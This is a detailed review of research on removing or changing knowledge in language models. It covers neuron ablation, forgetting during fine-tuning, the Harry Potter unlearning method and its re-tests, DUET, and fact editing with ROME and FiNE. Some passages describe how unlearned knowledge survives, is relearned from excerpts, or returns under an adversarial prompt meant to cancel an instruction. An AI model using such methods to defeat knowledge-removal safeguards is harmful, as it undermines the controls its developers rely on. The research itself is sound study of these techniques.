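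They then trained the models on German until each reached 70 per cent accuracy. The model with early German needed 14.3 per cent fewer steps than the French-only model. To check whether any early second language would have helped as much, they also trained models on English and then French. The model with early German needed 12.8 per cent fewer steps than these, so most of the benefit came from German itself.

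To locate the trace, Plantinga and colleagues swapped groups of layers between the German-then-French model and the French-only model. They write in the abstract that swapping the first four of the encoder's 12 layers eliminated the advantage, but in the results they report only that this swap reduced it most. The early layers of a speech model process basic properties of sound, so facts or attitudes in a text model may leave their traces elsewhere. But if they too are in early layers, pruning the late layers, where a concept's most salient neurons tend to be, would leave the traces in place.

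### Why behaviour changes before representations

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, studied how such traces survive ordinary fine-tuning, without removing any neurons. They trained a 12.6-million-parameter transformer on an artificial language in which each symbol can be replaced by any of six pairs of simpler symbols. Four rounds of replacement turn one symbol into a sequence of 16 tokens. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on sequences that used only three of the six pairs for each symbol.

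The share of the model's output written with the deleted rules soon fell from about half to almost none. Its ability to understand them lasted far longer. When Luo and colleagues rewrote part of a sequence with a deleted rule, the model's internal vector hardly changed, so it still treated the old and the permitted phrasings as equivalent. It could also still use text written with deleted rules to predict what came next. This ability declined only after orders of magnitude more training steps.

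A test based on prompts would have missed the model's knowledge of the deleted rules. When Luo and colleagues gave the model the first half of a sequence written partly with those rules, it continued almost entirely with permitted ones, even though it needed the deleted rules to interpret the prompt.

Luo and colleagues explain the two speeds by the way training moves the weights. Let η be the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and t the number of steps. If the steps keep pushing a weight in the same direction, its total movement grows in proportion to ηt. If the direction of the steps varies at random, many of them cancel out, and the movement grows in proportion to η√t. To move a weight by a distance d therefore takes

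- about d/η steps under a steady push
- about (d/η)² steps under random noise

Lowering the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.00003 should make the steady change take 3.3 times as many steps and the random one about 11 times as many. In the experiments, the change in output slowed as predicted for a steady change, and the loss of understanding slowed as predicted for a random one. Luo and colleagues also changed the loss so that it stopped penalising words once the model had made them very unlikely. The understanding faded at the same rate as before, so continued suppression was not the cause.

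This means long fine-tuning may eventually remove an old association, but the random drift that removes it could also wear away anything else that the fine-tuning texts don't use. Luo and colleagues were able to prevent the loss with a strong enough pull towards the original weights, or speed it up with weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights towards zero. Someone who adds such a pull to protect the rest of the model may therefore also preserve the association they want to remove.

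Longer fine-tuning also slowed relearning. Luo and colleagues retrained the model on the full language and counted the steps until deleted rules again made up 45 per cent of its output, close to the normal 50 per cent. Models that had stopped using the rules but still understood them relearned those at the three higher levels much faster than a new model could learn them. After the longest fine-tuning, only the top level kept this advantage. This test used a single training run.

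Relearning time began to rise while the model still understood the old rules, because longer fine-tuning had made those rules less probable and retraining first had to undo that. At the lowest level, the fine-tuned model was always slower than a new one, even when it still understood the rules. Slow relearning therefore does not prove erasure, but fast relearning is better evidence that something survived, provided the comparison model started without the old material and was otherwise similar.

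The same pattern appeared in a small model trained on English and French. After fine-tuning on English alone, it almost stopped writing French within 100 steps. Retraining from that point restored its French almost immediately, but retraining after 1,000 steps of English took nearly as long as teaching French to a model that had only ever learned English. In Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of code-writing models, Luo and colleagues found this pattern in only some of their tests, which involved formatting habits such as indentation.

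These results suggest that a model that has just learned a new answer may still contain most of what produced the old one. They don't show how long a fact or an attitude would survive in a large current model.

### Switching neurons off compared with fine-tuning

Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, tried both ablation and fine-tuning on Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model. They use "neuron" for a single weight in the cross-attention layers, which connect the words of the prompt to the image. Zeroing 23 weights for "Van Gogh" removed the painter's style but also changed unrelated pictures, such as one of a realistic man. Zeroing 14 for "dog" did not stop the model from generating dogs. Mansi and colleagues infer that the weights serve several concepts and that "dog" is spread over much more of the network, but they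 show only sample images for this test, not scores. In *Forget-It-All* (2026), sparing some neurons that were not specific to any one concept improved an image model's pictures after unlearning, which fits the idea that concepts share neurons. When Mansi and colleagues fine-tuned the model, reselecting the weights at every step, a score for Van Gogh's style fell from 0.88 to 0.18, and a score for the other things in the prompt fell from 0.93 to 0.82. In a separate test on nudity, retraining the erased model on 349 nude images raised the share of explicit output only from 0.28 to 0.38 per cent, but this retraining lasted just 30 steps.

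A more useful experiment for changing what a language model associates with a topic would compare fine-tuning alone with ablation followed by the same fine-tuning. No published study appears to have done this with neuron ablation and a new association, though a small one could easily have gone unnoticed. The comparison would also need a third model with the same number of random neurons removed, because the DistilGPT2 results show that removing random neurons can have a larger effect than removing targeted ones.

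The closest experiment uses sparse-autoencoder features instead of neurons. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) examines how models pick up behaviour from texts that warn against it. Holding four features linked to the unwanted behaviour at zero while the model generated text had no effect, and the behaviour still appeared 88 per cent of the time. Fine-tuning the model with the same features held at zero reduced the rate to 0 per cent, with a modest loss of coding ability.

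The paper attributes the first result to other parts of the network compensating for the missing features. But increasing the features to two or five times their normal strength had no significant effect either, so they may not have been driving the behaviour at all. In that case, fine-tuning alone could have removed it. The two figures compare switching features off during use with switching them off during training. Measuring what switching them off added to the training would require running the same fine-tuning with the features left on.

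Luo and colleagues trained their model on new associations without using ablation. They replaced all the rules at one level of their artificial language with newly drawn ones and fine-tuned the model on the result. The model first fell back on simpler patterns that still worked, then learned the new rules much more slowly. It took longer to learn new rules at a lower level because it also had to relearn the levels built on top of them. If associations in a real model depend on each other similarly, teaching a new answer could take far more training than suppressing the old one.

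Choosing which neurons to train may be more useful than choosing which to delete. *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (2024) freezes every parameter except a fact's degenerate, or interchangeable, knowledge neurons, then trains those neurons on new facts. The model learned them about as accurately as with ordinary fine-tuning and kept significantly more of its old knowledge. Training other sets of neurons gave worse results, so the choice of neurons mattered as well as their number.

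## Replacement by fine-tuning: the Harry Potter experiment and its re-tests

Fine-tuning can give a model new associations for a whole topic without anyone choosing neurons. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to fine-tune the chat version of Llama-2-7B to continue any text about Harry Potter as if it had never been trained on the seven novels. When asked who Harry Potter is, the fine-tuned model described him as a British actor, writer and director.

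Eldan and Russinovich give two reasons why the obvious alternative, penalising the books' own words by gradient ascent, fails. First, in a sentence where Harry introduces himself with "My name is", predicting "Harry" requires only ordinary English, so penalising the word would damage the model's handling of that phrase. Second, after "Harry Potter's two best friends are", the original model gives nearly all the probability to "Ron" or "Hermione". Lowering the probability of "Ron" takes many steps, because the gradient is small when a word's probability is high, and "Hermione" then becomes the most likely word. The model therefore needs a substitute word to learn at each position, which Eldan and Russinovich call the generic prediction.

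### The reinforced model

Nobody had a copy of Llama-2 trained without the Harry Potter books, but it was easy to train one further on them. Eldan and Russinovich trained a copy for three passes through the novels (2.1 million tokens) and a million tokens of generated discussions, blog posts and encyclopedia-style entries. This "reinforced" model produces Harry Potter content with little prompting. For example, it continues "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione, even though the prompt doesn't mention the books.

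Words whose scores rise in the reinforced model are probably tied to the books, so the formula lowers them:

v_generic = v_baseline − α × ReLU(v_reinforced − v_baseline)

Each v is the list of pre-softmax scores for every token in the vocabulary. Because of the ReLU, tokens whose scores fell keep their original scores. Eldan and Russinovich set α, the strength of the correction, to 5.

The table shows a worked example with three candidates for the word after "Harry Potter studies". The baseline scores are the logarithms of real baseline probabilities, shifted so that "the" is at zero. The reinforced scores are invented because the paper does not print any.

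| Next word | Baseline probability | Baseline score | Reinforced score (invented) | ReLU of the difference | Generic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| magic | 0.224 | 0.96 | 1.46 | 0.50 | −1.54 |
| at | 0.167 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.20 | −0.34 |
| the | 0.086 | 0.00 | −0.20 | 0 | 0.00 |

"Magic" drops from first place to last, and "the" becomes the word the model is trained to predict. Without ReLU, "the" would have gained one point just because its score fell in the reinforced model.

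The formula estimates the effect of the original training on the books from the effect of further training on them. This estimate fails when the original model already predicts a word with near certainty, since further training can hardly raise the word's score. It also fails when the reinforced model merely ranks "Hermione" first where the original ranked "Ron" first. The score for "Ron" is then lower in the reinforced model, so the formula doesn't penalize it.

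### Swapping the names

The other part of the method replaces the books' distinctive expressions with generic ones. Eldan and Russinovich had GPT-4 list these expressions from passages of the books and propose a replacement for each. The dictionary had about 1,500 entries, including "Jon" for "Harry", "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts" and "Skyball" for "Quidditch". They ran the swapped text through the original model and used its predictions as fine-tuning targets for the unswapped text. The model thus learns to continue a sentence about Harry Potter as it would continue the same sentence about Jon.

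Eldan and Russinovich wanted to break the link between Harry Potter and magic, so they kept the original names in the input and changed the targets. Giving "Harry" the embedding of "Jon" would have been simpler, but it would have left the story in the model under another name.

Swapping terms also introduces errors. When Harry introduces himself, the target becomes "Hi, my name is Jon", and models trained on such targets produced inconsistent text. To reduce this, Eldan and Russinovich excluded repeated appearances of a distinctive term from the loss and lowered the scores of replacements for terms that had already appeared.

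The final method combines the two ingredients by taking the formula's baseline scores from the swapped text, while the reinforced scores still come from the original text. If "magic" scores −1 after "Jon studies", the difference from the reinforced score is 2.46, and the generic score is −1 − 5 × 2.46 = −13.3. The penalty now includes whatever the name "Harry Potter" adds to the score, so it also works where the original model was already certain.

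The word with the highest generic score became the target at each position. In one passage where characters point their wands, the target after "They directed their" was "gaze". About 150 training steps were enough. This took about one GPU hour according to the abstract, but half an hour on four GPUs, or two GPU hours, according to the main text. Meta's original training took more than 184,000 GPU hours.

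### Familiarity and general ability

The main score, familiarity, comes from 300 prompts based on passages from the books. GPT-4 classifies each completion by whether it reveals something about Harry Potter that the prompt did not contain. A completion with an explicit detail counts as 1, one that only shares the books' themes counts as 0.2, and the total is divided by the number of prompts. A second version uses 30 prompts and averages the probability the tested model assigns to next words specific to the books. The other rows in the table are standard tests of science knowledge, reading and common sense.

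| Measure | Original model | After 20 steps | After 120 steps | Name swapping alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity, completions | 0.290 | 0.040 | 0.007 | matched to the full method |
| Familiarity, probabilities | 0.244 | 0.062 | 0.006 | – |
| ARC-challenge | 0.440 | 0.431 | 0.414 | 0.40 |
| ARC-easy | 0.744 | 0.746 | 0.724 | 0.70 |
| BoolQ | 0.807 | 0.802 | 0.796 | 0.79 |
| HellaSwag | 0.577 | 0.569 | 0.557 | 0.54 |
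| OpenBookQA | 0.338 | 0.336 | 0.328 | 0.33 |
| PIQA | 0.767 | 0.775 | 0.760 | 0.75 |
| WinoGrande | 0.663 | 0.676 | 0.657 | 0.61 |

A familiarity of 0.007 means that two of 300 completions contained an explicit detail. Each general score fell by less than three percentage points.

Most of the drop in familiarity came within 20 steps, but single associations could last longer. The probability of "magic" after "Harry Potter studies" was 0.224 at the start and still 0.219 at 20 steps. The printed table first shows it as zero at 120 steps, when the probability of "the" was 0.574. That zero may be a rounding effect. In the table for another prompt, the probabilities of two tokens add up to 1 at the start, which suggests that Eldan and Russinovich dropped unlikely words before calculating the figures.

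They also tested each ingredient alone. With the reinforced model but no name swapping, familiarity never fell by more than "a factor of 0.3", which probably means 30 per cent, and the method failed completely on the prompt about Harry's best friends. Name swapping alone could match the full method on familiarity, but it harmed the model's other abilities more, most clearly on WinoGrande. Swapping therefore caused most of the forgetting, and adding the reinforced model reduced the harm to other abilities.

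However, nobody chose the new associations. For example, the fine-tuned model named a talking cat and a dragon as Harry's best friends. To get a particular new answer, someone would have to write it into the targets. This method would not make the model give an honest "I don't know".

### Eight further tests

Eldan and Russinovich released their model and invited others to look for remaining knowledge. In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) measured a familiarity of about 0.09, 77 per cent below that of the original Llama-2. Eldan and Russinovich's own figures imply a fall of 98 per cent. The gap is probably due in part to Lynch and colleagues using a newer version of GPT-4 as the scorer.

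The forgetting carried over fairly well to other wordings. With prompts in Spanish and Russian, the fine-tuned model was less familiar with the books than the original model, but the comparison is weak because the original model did poorly in those languages. Prompts designed to bring out suppressed knowledge raised the fine-tuned model's familiarity above 0.09, but it stayed below the original model's.

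Lynch and colleagues got a different result with 1,239 trivia questions written by GPT-4. The fine-tuned model did slightly better than the original on short-answer questions and only slightly worse on questions with two options. They suggest that familiarity scores make this method look more effective than it is, because a high score requires words specific to the books, which the training taught the model to avoid. This explains the two-option results better than the short-answer results, since choosing between A and B requires no such words, while short answers often need a name. The question format may matter more for the short answers, because the training worked mainly on continuing passages of text.

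Probes of the model's internal state found the same thing. They could read the right answers to easy questions as accurately from the fine-tuned model as from the original, with a small gap on hard questions. Probe results alone don't show whether the model uses this information, but together with the trivia scores they are strong evidence that much of the knowledge survived.

Lynch and colleagues also trained both models further on excerpts from the first three books. After 8,000 sentences, about a tenth of the series, the fine-tuned model had a familiarity score close to the original Llama-2's. This is weaker evidence that the fine-tuned model had retained some knowledge of the books, because the excerpts contain the characters' names, which the score counts, and the study had no comparison model that had never been trained on the books.

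The side effects were larger than the general benchmarks suggested. Lynch and colleagues wrote about 50 prompts on each of five related subjects: English mythology, *Dungeons & Dragons*, *The Lord of the Rings*, *The Wizard of Oz* and the production of the Harry Potter films. The model's familiarity fell in four of the five, with notable losses in English mythology and film production. The films are arguably part of the target topic, but English mythology is not, so the loss there is a failure of locality that a test such as HellaSwag would hardly detect.

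### An instruction as the cheaper rival

If fine-tuning mainly stops the model from using certain words, an instruction might work as well. In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) put a short instruction before each of the 300 prompts, telling the model to answer as if it had never known the books. This halved the familiarity of Llama-2-7B, but only 20 steps of fine-tuning lowered it further. Lynch and colleagues, using different instructions, also found that prompting was less effective than fine-tuning.

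Larger models followed the instruction better. Llama-2-13B with the instruction scored lower than the 7B model fine-tuned for 20 steps, and GPT-4 scored lower than every Llama-2 model, fine-tuned or not. Thaker and colleagues acknowledge that this compares models of different sizes. Nobody had fine-tuned the larger models in the same way.

The instruction also hurt Llama-2-7B's performance on general tests. Two of the four scores barely changed, but ARC-easy fell from 0.744 to 0.639 and HellaSwag from 0.577 to 0.189. HellaSwag offers four options, so 0.189 is worse than guessing, and the instruction probably disrupted how the model handled the question format. On TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, a similar instruction failed because it did not change the answers at all.

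Thaker and colleagues assume that users can only send ordinary questions to a model on someone else's server, and they do not claim that a prompt removes anything from the weights. For this setting, they ask researchers to show that fine-tuning does better than a prompt. The Harry Potter method passes this test on Llama-2-7B.

### The original caveats

Eldan and Russinovich had expected some of these results. They wrote that testing with prompts and completions could miss knowledge that other methods would reveal, and they reported a few leaks themselves, such as "Hogwarts" appearing in a list of fictional schools. They described the leaked information as the kind found in Wikipedia, and suspected that it remained because the training text did not cover material outside the books. The trivia results suggest that the model retained more than this.

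They also warned that the method might remove more than the content of the books, including what the model had learned from articles about them, and proposed training on those articles to restore it. That could restore the lost knowledge of film production, but it might also bring back some of the plot.

Their most important caveat is that the method may work less well on other topics. Harry Potter is full of invented names that a dictionary can replace, and GPT-4 could draw on existing knowledge of the books to compile that dictionary. A textbook or a political view has few such words. Replacing a politician's name would change who the text is about, but it is much harder to identify a generic counterpart for an argument.

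### Averaging over many replacement names

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter*, improved the substitution step and applied it to 100 real people, excluding celebrities. One was Wilhelm Wattenbach, a German historian born in Rantzau. To predict the next word after "Wilhelm Wattenbach was born in", they replaced his name with another person's and instructed the model to use its knowledge of that person. Wherever the replacement name appeared in the predictions, they moved its probability back to Wattenbach's name. This last step keeps the text about the same man, avoiding the problem behind "my name is Jon".

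They repeated this with 20 names and averaged the predictions. If each name led the model to give a different town a 90 per cent probability, the average would give each town only 4.5 per cent, so the new model would have no single false birthplace to learn. In over 90 per cent of its answers about the erased people, the model trained on these averages responded that the information was unavailable, although the training text consisted only of their Wikipedia pages. The model also kept most of its other knowledge without a retain set.

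Averaging is a drawback if the aim is to imitate a model that never saw the material. On TOFU, using one replacement name came closer to the retrained model than using 20, because the retrained model tends to be confident even when it is guessing. Liu and colleagues re-implemented the original method without access to its code, and their version did not reach the benchmark's usual threshold of 0.05. This may partly reflect differences between their version and the original.

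### Where the method stands in 2026

Recent work still trains models on substitute predictions but often obtains them without swapping names. *DUET* (Zhong, Yang and Zhu, 2026) uses the kind of instruction that Thaker and colleagues tested. It trains the model to reproduce, without the instruction, the token scores it gave with the instruction. Only the 1,000 highest-scoring tokens at the start of the answer are matched. The Harry Potter training set had 100 questions totalling 1,319 tokens, plus general questions to protect the model's other knowledge.

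The table shows how much Llama-3.2-3B's answers overlap with the correct ones, scored out of 100. The adversarial test adds a prompt meant to cancel the instruction.

| Model | Harry Potter, 500 questions (lower is better) | The same under the adversarial test | Other subjects (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.0 | 40.6 | 84.3 |
| With the instruction | 4.5 | 37.6 | 80.1 |
| DUET | 6.0 | 7.3 | 78.3 |

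Training the change into the weights made it much harder to cancel than prompting did, an advantage that was still uncertain after the 2024 comparisons. But DUET trains the model to refuse, and a refusal scores near zero whether or not the weights still encode the answer. Zhong and colleagues list this as an open problem.

The reinforced-model formula also has successors in *UCD* (2025) and *Divergence Decoding* (2026), which correct a large model's scores using the difference between the scores of two small models, only one of which has learned the unwanted material. This compares a model that has learned the material directly with one that hasn't, instead of assuming that further training on it has the same effect as the first training. If the small models were as large as the main one and the correction's strength, α, were 1, the result would be exactly the scores of a model retrained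 without the material, but the correction would then be unnecessary. Dine and Furon (2026), in *Behavioral Guarantees for Proxy-Based Unlearning*, note that recent language-model methods set the strength by hand. They derive a largest safe value under stated conditions, but tested it only on classifiers.

Harry Potter remains a common test case, and *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Knowledge?* (2025) audits the model released in 2023. Other text may work better than the books for training a model to forget them. In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025), generated textbook-style chapters worked better than excerpts from the novels.

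*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) provides the missing comparison model on a small scale. It describes a 1-billion-parameter model trained on web text and the seven books, with a switchable component for the books, and a second model of the same size trained only on the web text. The component has to be built in before training starts, so this method cannot be applied to a model that is already trained, such as Llama-2.

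*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) suggests how much a substitution would have to cover in an already trained model. It maps the seven books as 1,862 people, places and things joined by 4,122 relations, then looks for chains of other facts that support a given fact. In Qwen3.5-27B, it found about 20 such chains for each of 200 target facts. Breaking the link between a name and a fact could leave many of these chains intact.

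## Fact-editing experiments: giving one subject a new answer

The Harry Potter method gave the model whatever new associations its substitute predictions contained. Fact editing is narrower, because the researcher picks one association and gives it one new answer. Researchers usually represent a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Edmund Neupert, plays the instrument, piano). An edit keeps the subject and relation and replaces the object.

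Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), and researchers routinely compare later methods with it. ROME first searches for where the model recalls facts, then changes the weights there.

### Causal tracing

A knock-out removes one signal from a working model, while causal tracing restores one signal to a disrupted model. In an example from Meng and colleagues, the prompt is "The Space Needle is in downtown" and the answer is Seattle.

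The method needs three runs. In the first, the experimenter records the model's internal state at every token and layer. In the second, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, so the model no longer recognises the Space Needle and Seattle becomes unlikely. The third run repeats the noisy one but puts back a single state from the first. The effect of that state is

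effect = P(Seattle) with the state restored − P(Seattle) with noise alone

In a hypothetical example, noise lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.1, and restoring one state raises it to 0.5. The state's effect is that increase of 0.4.

Meng and colleagues concluded from such traces that a feed-forward block in the middle layers retrieves the fact at the last token of the subject, and that attention near the top of the model then copies it to the position where the model predicts the next word. But a large effect shows only that the restored state carries information that helps recover the answer. Earlier layers may have supplied that information, so the trace doesn't prove that the weights at that point store the fact.

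### The rank-one change

ROME edits W, the second matrix of one feed-forward block, and treats it as a memory that maps keys to values. Geva and colleagues applied these terms to single neurons, but in ROME the key is the full list of neuron activations in the block at the subject's last token, and the value is the block's full output.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applies ROME to a different type of network, sets out the steps simply. The experimenter runs the prompt and records the key, k\*. Gradient descent then finds an output, v\*, that makes the model give the new answer when it replaces the block's normal output. Finally, the experimenter adds a matrix to W so that the key produces the new value:

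new W = W + (v\* − Wk\*) × (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The first bracket is the gap between the output the experimenter wants and the block's current output. C records which neurons tend to activate together in a large sample of text, and multiplying by its inverse steers the change away from patterns common in that text. The denominator scales the change so that k\* produces exactly v\*. The added matrix is "rank-one", meaning it is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this structure to identify the edited layer.

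The same formula gives the effect on every other prompt. If a prompt produces the key k, the edit shifts the block's output by a fraction of the same gap:

share = (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

A prompt with a share of 1 gets the whole change, and one with a share of 0 is unaffected. For a good edit, paraphrases should have shares near 1 and unrelated prompts near 0.

The three-neuron toy model from the first section shows the trade-off. The Eiffel Tower's key is (2, 1, 1), its score for "Paris minus Rome" is 4, and the edit's target is −4. The Louvre's key is (1, 2, 0), and the paraphrase "Visitors will find the Eiffel Tower in" has the key (2, 1, 0). One version of the edit leaves out C. In the other, the Louvre's key dominates the text sample so strongly that the Louvre's share of the edit falls to zero.

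| State of the toy model | Weights of neurons 1, 2, 3 | Eiffel Tower: P(Rome) | Paraphrase: P(Rome) | Louvre: P(Paris) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 0.5, −0.5 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| Edit that ignores C | −0.67, −0.83, −1.83 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Edit that protects the Louvre | −1.43, 2.21, −3.36 | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.95 |

Both edits succeed on the original prompt. The first also changes the answer for the Louvre to Rome, because the Louvre's share is 0.67. The second leaves the Louvre's answer unchanged but works less well on the paraphrase. A real block has thousands of neurons, which makes it easier to separate keys, but it also has far more keys to protect.

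Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of false facts to write into a model, with 7,500 edits in GPT-2 XL and 2,000 in GPT-J. Ordinary fine-tuning gave the new answer every time in GPT-J but got nearly 90 per cent of prompts about neighbouring subjects wrong. They report that every other method they tried either spread the new answer to unrelated subjects or failed to generalise, while ROME did well on both counts.

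ROME can alter the value of every neuron in the block rather than singling out particular ones. Each neuron's value changes in proportion to its entry in C⁻¹k\*. ROME adds a matrix to the old weights, so anyone who has kept that matrix can subtract it and recover the old answer.

### FiNE and the next Olympic host

Since ROME's key comes from the subject, different questions about the same subject may produce similar keys and receive much of the same change. *Precise Localization of Memories* gives a schematic example in which an editor changes the next Olympic host city from Tokyo to Los Angeles. The edited model then also answers Los Angeles when asked about the previous host city. The paper measures this problem and proposes a method to reduce it, FiNE, which edits only a few neurons.

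FiNE looks for neurons that directly promote the old answer. For each token t of that answer, neuron i receives the score

score = activation of neuron i at the prompt's last token × effect of its value on the score of t

The second factor comes from multiplying the neuron's value vector by the model's output matrix. This takes much less computation than integrated gradients, but it leaves out any influence that passes through later layers. For the citizenship of the actor Pooja Hegde, the top three neurons in GPT-J promoted words such as "Delhi", "Mumbai" and "India".

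FiNE keeps the highest-scoring neurons for each token and learns a vector to add to each one's value. Training minimises

loss = edit loss + α × drift + β × repetition penalty

The edit loss rewards the new answer. The drift term compares the model's predictions within the prompt before and after the edit, and the last term discourages repetitive output such as "Los Angeles Los Angeles". FiNE never selects neurons from the last few layers. Without this restriction, the edited LLaMA-2 kept fewer of the subject's other attributes, and its text repeated itself much more.

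An edit involves about 20 neurons. In GPT-J, that means changing about 79,000 numbers, compared with 67 million for ROME and 340 million for MEMIT. MEMIT is a successor to ROME that spreads its change over several neighbouring layers so that it can edit many facts at once.

The paper tests locality by checking whether the subject's other attributes stay the same and whether a subject with several correct answers keeps the ones that the edit didn't target.

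| Model and locality test | ROME | MEMIT | FiNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, other attributes | 37.4% | 53.2% | 84.2% |
| GPT-J, other correct answers | 33.1% | 40.7% | 54.2% |
| LLaMA-2, other attributes | 49.1% | 45.0% | 92.6% |
| LLaMA-2, other correct answers | 40.5% | 40.1% | 65.0% |
| LLaMA-3, other attributes | 41.9% | 39.5% | 90.5% |
| LLaMA-3, other correct answers | 31.5% | 32.4% | 63.0% |

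All three methods gave the new answer at least 98 per cent of the time, so FiNE's locality scores don't come from failed edits. In one example, the edit changed the actor Jean Smart's occupation to cello teacher. LLaMA-2 then also gave her birthplace as the Czech Republic after ROME and Hungary after MEMIT, but still gave Seattle after FiNE. However, FiNE made the generated text more repetitive. The fluency score, which falls as word sequences repeat, was 612 for the original GPT-J, 600 after ROME and 546 after FiNE.

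The benchmark suits FiNE, however. Fewer than 1 per cent of its locality prompts are about a different subject, so it mostly tests for the kind of error ROME is prone to. FiNE may instead change answers about other subjects, because a neuron that promotes "India" probably helps the model answer questions about many people and places, and the new vector takes effect whenever that neuron is active. A fair test would also include prompts about other Indian actors.

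### Fine-tuning 1 per cent of the neurons

In *Editing Memories Through Few Targeted Neurons* (2025), Zhou, Wei and colleagues tested a second neuron-level method on questions about other subjects. They applied causal tracing to single feed-forward neurons. They added noise to the whole prompt, restored one neuron's activation at a time and measured how much of the right answer's probability came back. Across 1,000 facts in two small GPT-2 models, about 1 per cent of neurons made a clear contribution, and even these contributions were tiny. The largest in the example they plot are around 0.0003.

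The selected neurons depended more on the relation than on the subject. In GPT-2 small, the most common neuron for a relation was selected for 99 per cent of the facts with that relation, on average. Relations with similar meanings, such as "created by" and "developed by", also shared neurons. Editing those neurons to change the model's answer about who created one product could therefore also change its answers about who created others.

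Zhou and colleagues respond to this through the training data. They freeze everything except the chosen neurons' keys and values, then fine-tune on the new fact with random openings. They also train on prompts that combine the same relation with other subjects, and penalise any change in the model's predictions for these.

The table gives their results for about 2,000 edits in GPT-2 XL. Specificity is their measure of locality.

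| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 96.8% | 70.0% | 30.7% |
| ROME | 99.6% | 95.1% | 80.5% |
| MEMIT | 90.2% | 76.4% | 96.0% |
| Chosen neurons | 98.5% | 87.2% | 79.4% |
| Random neurons, same number | 94.5% | 66.0% | 32.1% |
| Chosen neurons, protective prompts picked at random | 98.5% | 88.6% | 56.9% |

Choosing the neurons and choosing the protective prompts each helped a great deal. With both, the method was far better than ordinary fine-tuning but slightly worse than ROME on all three measures. Confining an edit to selected neurons therefore doesn't guarantee better locality than ROME. The result depends on which unrelated prompts the test includes.

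### One added neuron

An editor can add a new neuron instead of changing existing ones. Wan, Lao and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation*, tested how much a single added neuron can do. They took 100 texts of about 100 tokens each, froze the original model and trained only the new neuron. Phi-2's output scored 98.6 out of 100 for similarity in meaning to the target text, and the output of GPT-J and Llama-3 scored 100.

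A neuron can do this because, although it outputs a single number, its key and value together contain about 5,000 adjustable weights in Phi-2 and 8,000 in the other two models. Wan and colleagues argue that the neuron steers a model that can already write, rather than storing the text from scratch. The test measures only how well the model fits the training text, not how it handles paraphrases or unrelated questions. The account of the test also leaves unclear whether each text had its own neuron.

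Their full editing method trains a separate set of neuron weights for each fact, rather than packing thousands of facts into one neuron, and then trains another network to generate suitable weights for each incoming question. A further network checks whether the question concerns an edited fact. If it doesn't, the added neuron's weights stay at zero. After 1,024 edits to Phi-2, 89 per cent of answers to unrelated questions stayed the same with this check and 54 per cent without it, so much of the method's ability to leave other answers alone comes from the check. All the original weights remain in place, so the old answer returns when the neuron is off.

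### Does tracing show where to edit?

Meng and colleagues took ROME's success as support for causal tracing. Their edits worked best at the last token of the subject, and generalisation and specificity peaked in the middle layers, where the traces were also strongest. They concluded that they had found where the model stores facts.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on individual facts from CounterFact, using GPT-J. They found no correlation between the strength of a fact's trace at a layer and how well an edit at that layer worked. If tracing found where a fact is stored, facts with a strong trace at a layer should have been easier to change there.

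The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Meng and colleagues compared layers by their average results, and the middle layers can be good for both tracing and editing without one explaining the other. In practice, researchers often use a preset layer instead of searching for one for each edit. ROME usually edits layer 6 in GPT-J, a choice based on averaged traces, and *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of edits to moral judgements, uses an editing toolkit's default layer.

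An edit can succeed somewhere other than where the fact is stored, because all layers add to the same residual stream. A strong enough push towards Los Angeles can outweigh the support for Tokyo, wherever that support comes from. The added neuron shows this most clearly. It did not exist when the model learned its associations, so it cannot have stored any of them, yet training it alone changed the model's output. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* argues more generally against inferring location from edits. It searches for the best possible edit at a given place and describes an example in which the evidence from editing looks strong but the localisation is clearly wrong.

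FiNE's locality gains don't clearly contradict this. Its advocates attribute the gains to more precise localisation, but their own control experiments in LLaMA-2 suggest another explanation for much of the gain.

| Edit in LLaMA-2 | New answer given | New answer given under another name for the subject | Other attributes unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, layer 5 | 98.7% | 72.2% | 49.1% |
| FiNE, neurons from layer 5 only | 99.0% | 73.7% | 80.2% |
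| FiNE, neurons from layer 25 only | 100.0% | 85.8% | 95.4% |
| FiNE, neurons from any allowed layer | 99.9% | 89.8% | 92.6% |
| FiNE's update on random neurons | 98.9% | 73.9% | 89.4% |

Editing random neurons still preserved 89.4 per cent of the other attributes, compared with 92.6 per cent for the chosen neurons. Most of FiNE's gain over ROME therefore comes from making a small change to a few neurons, whether or not they are related to the fact. Making this kind of change at the same layer as ROME raises the score from 49.1 to 80.2 per cent. The choice of neurons matters more for generalisation. When the test called the subject by another name, the model gave the new answer 89.8 per cent of the time after an edit to the chosen neurons and 73.9 per cent after an edit to random ones.

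Hase and colleagues can therefore be right about tracing even though neuron-level methods improve locality. Restricting an edit to certain neurons limits its side effects, and picking neurons that already promote the relevant words makes the new answer more robust, whether or not the model stores the fact in them.

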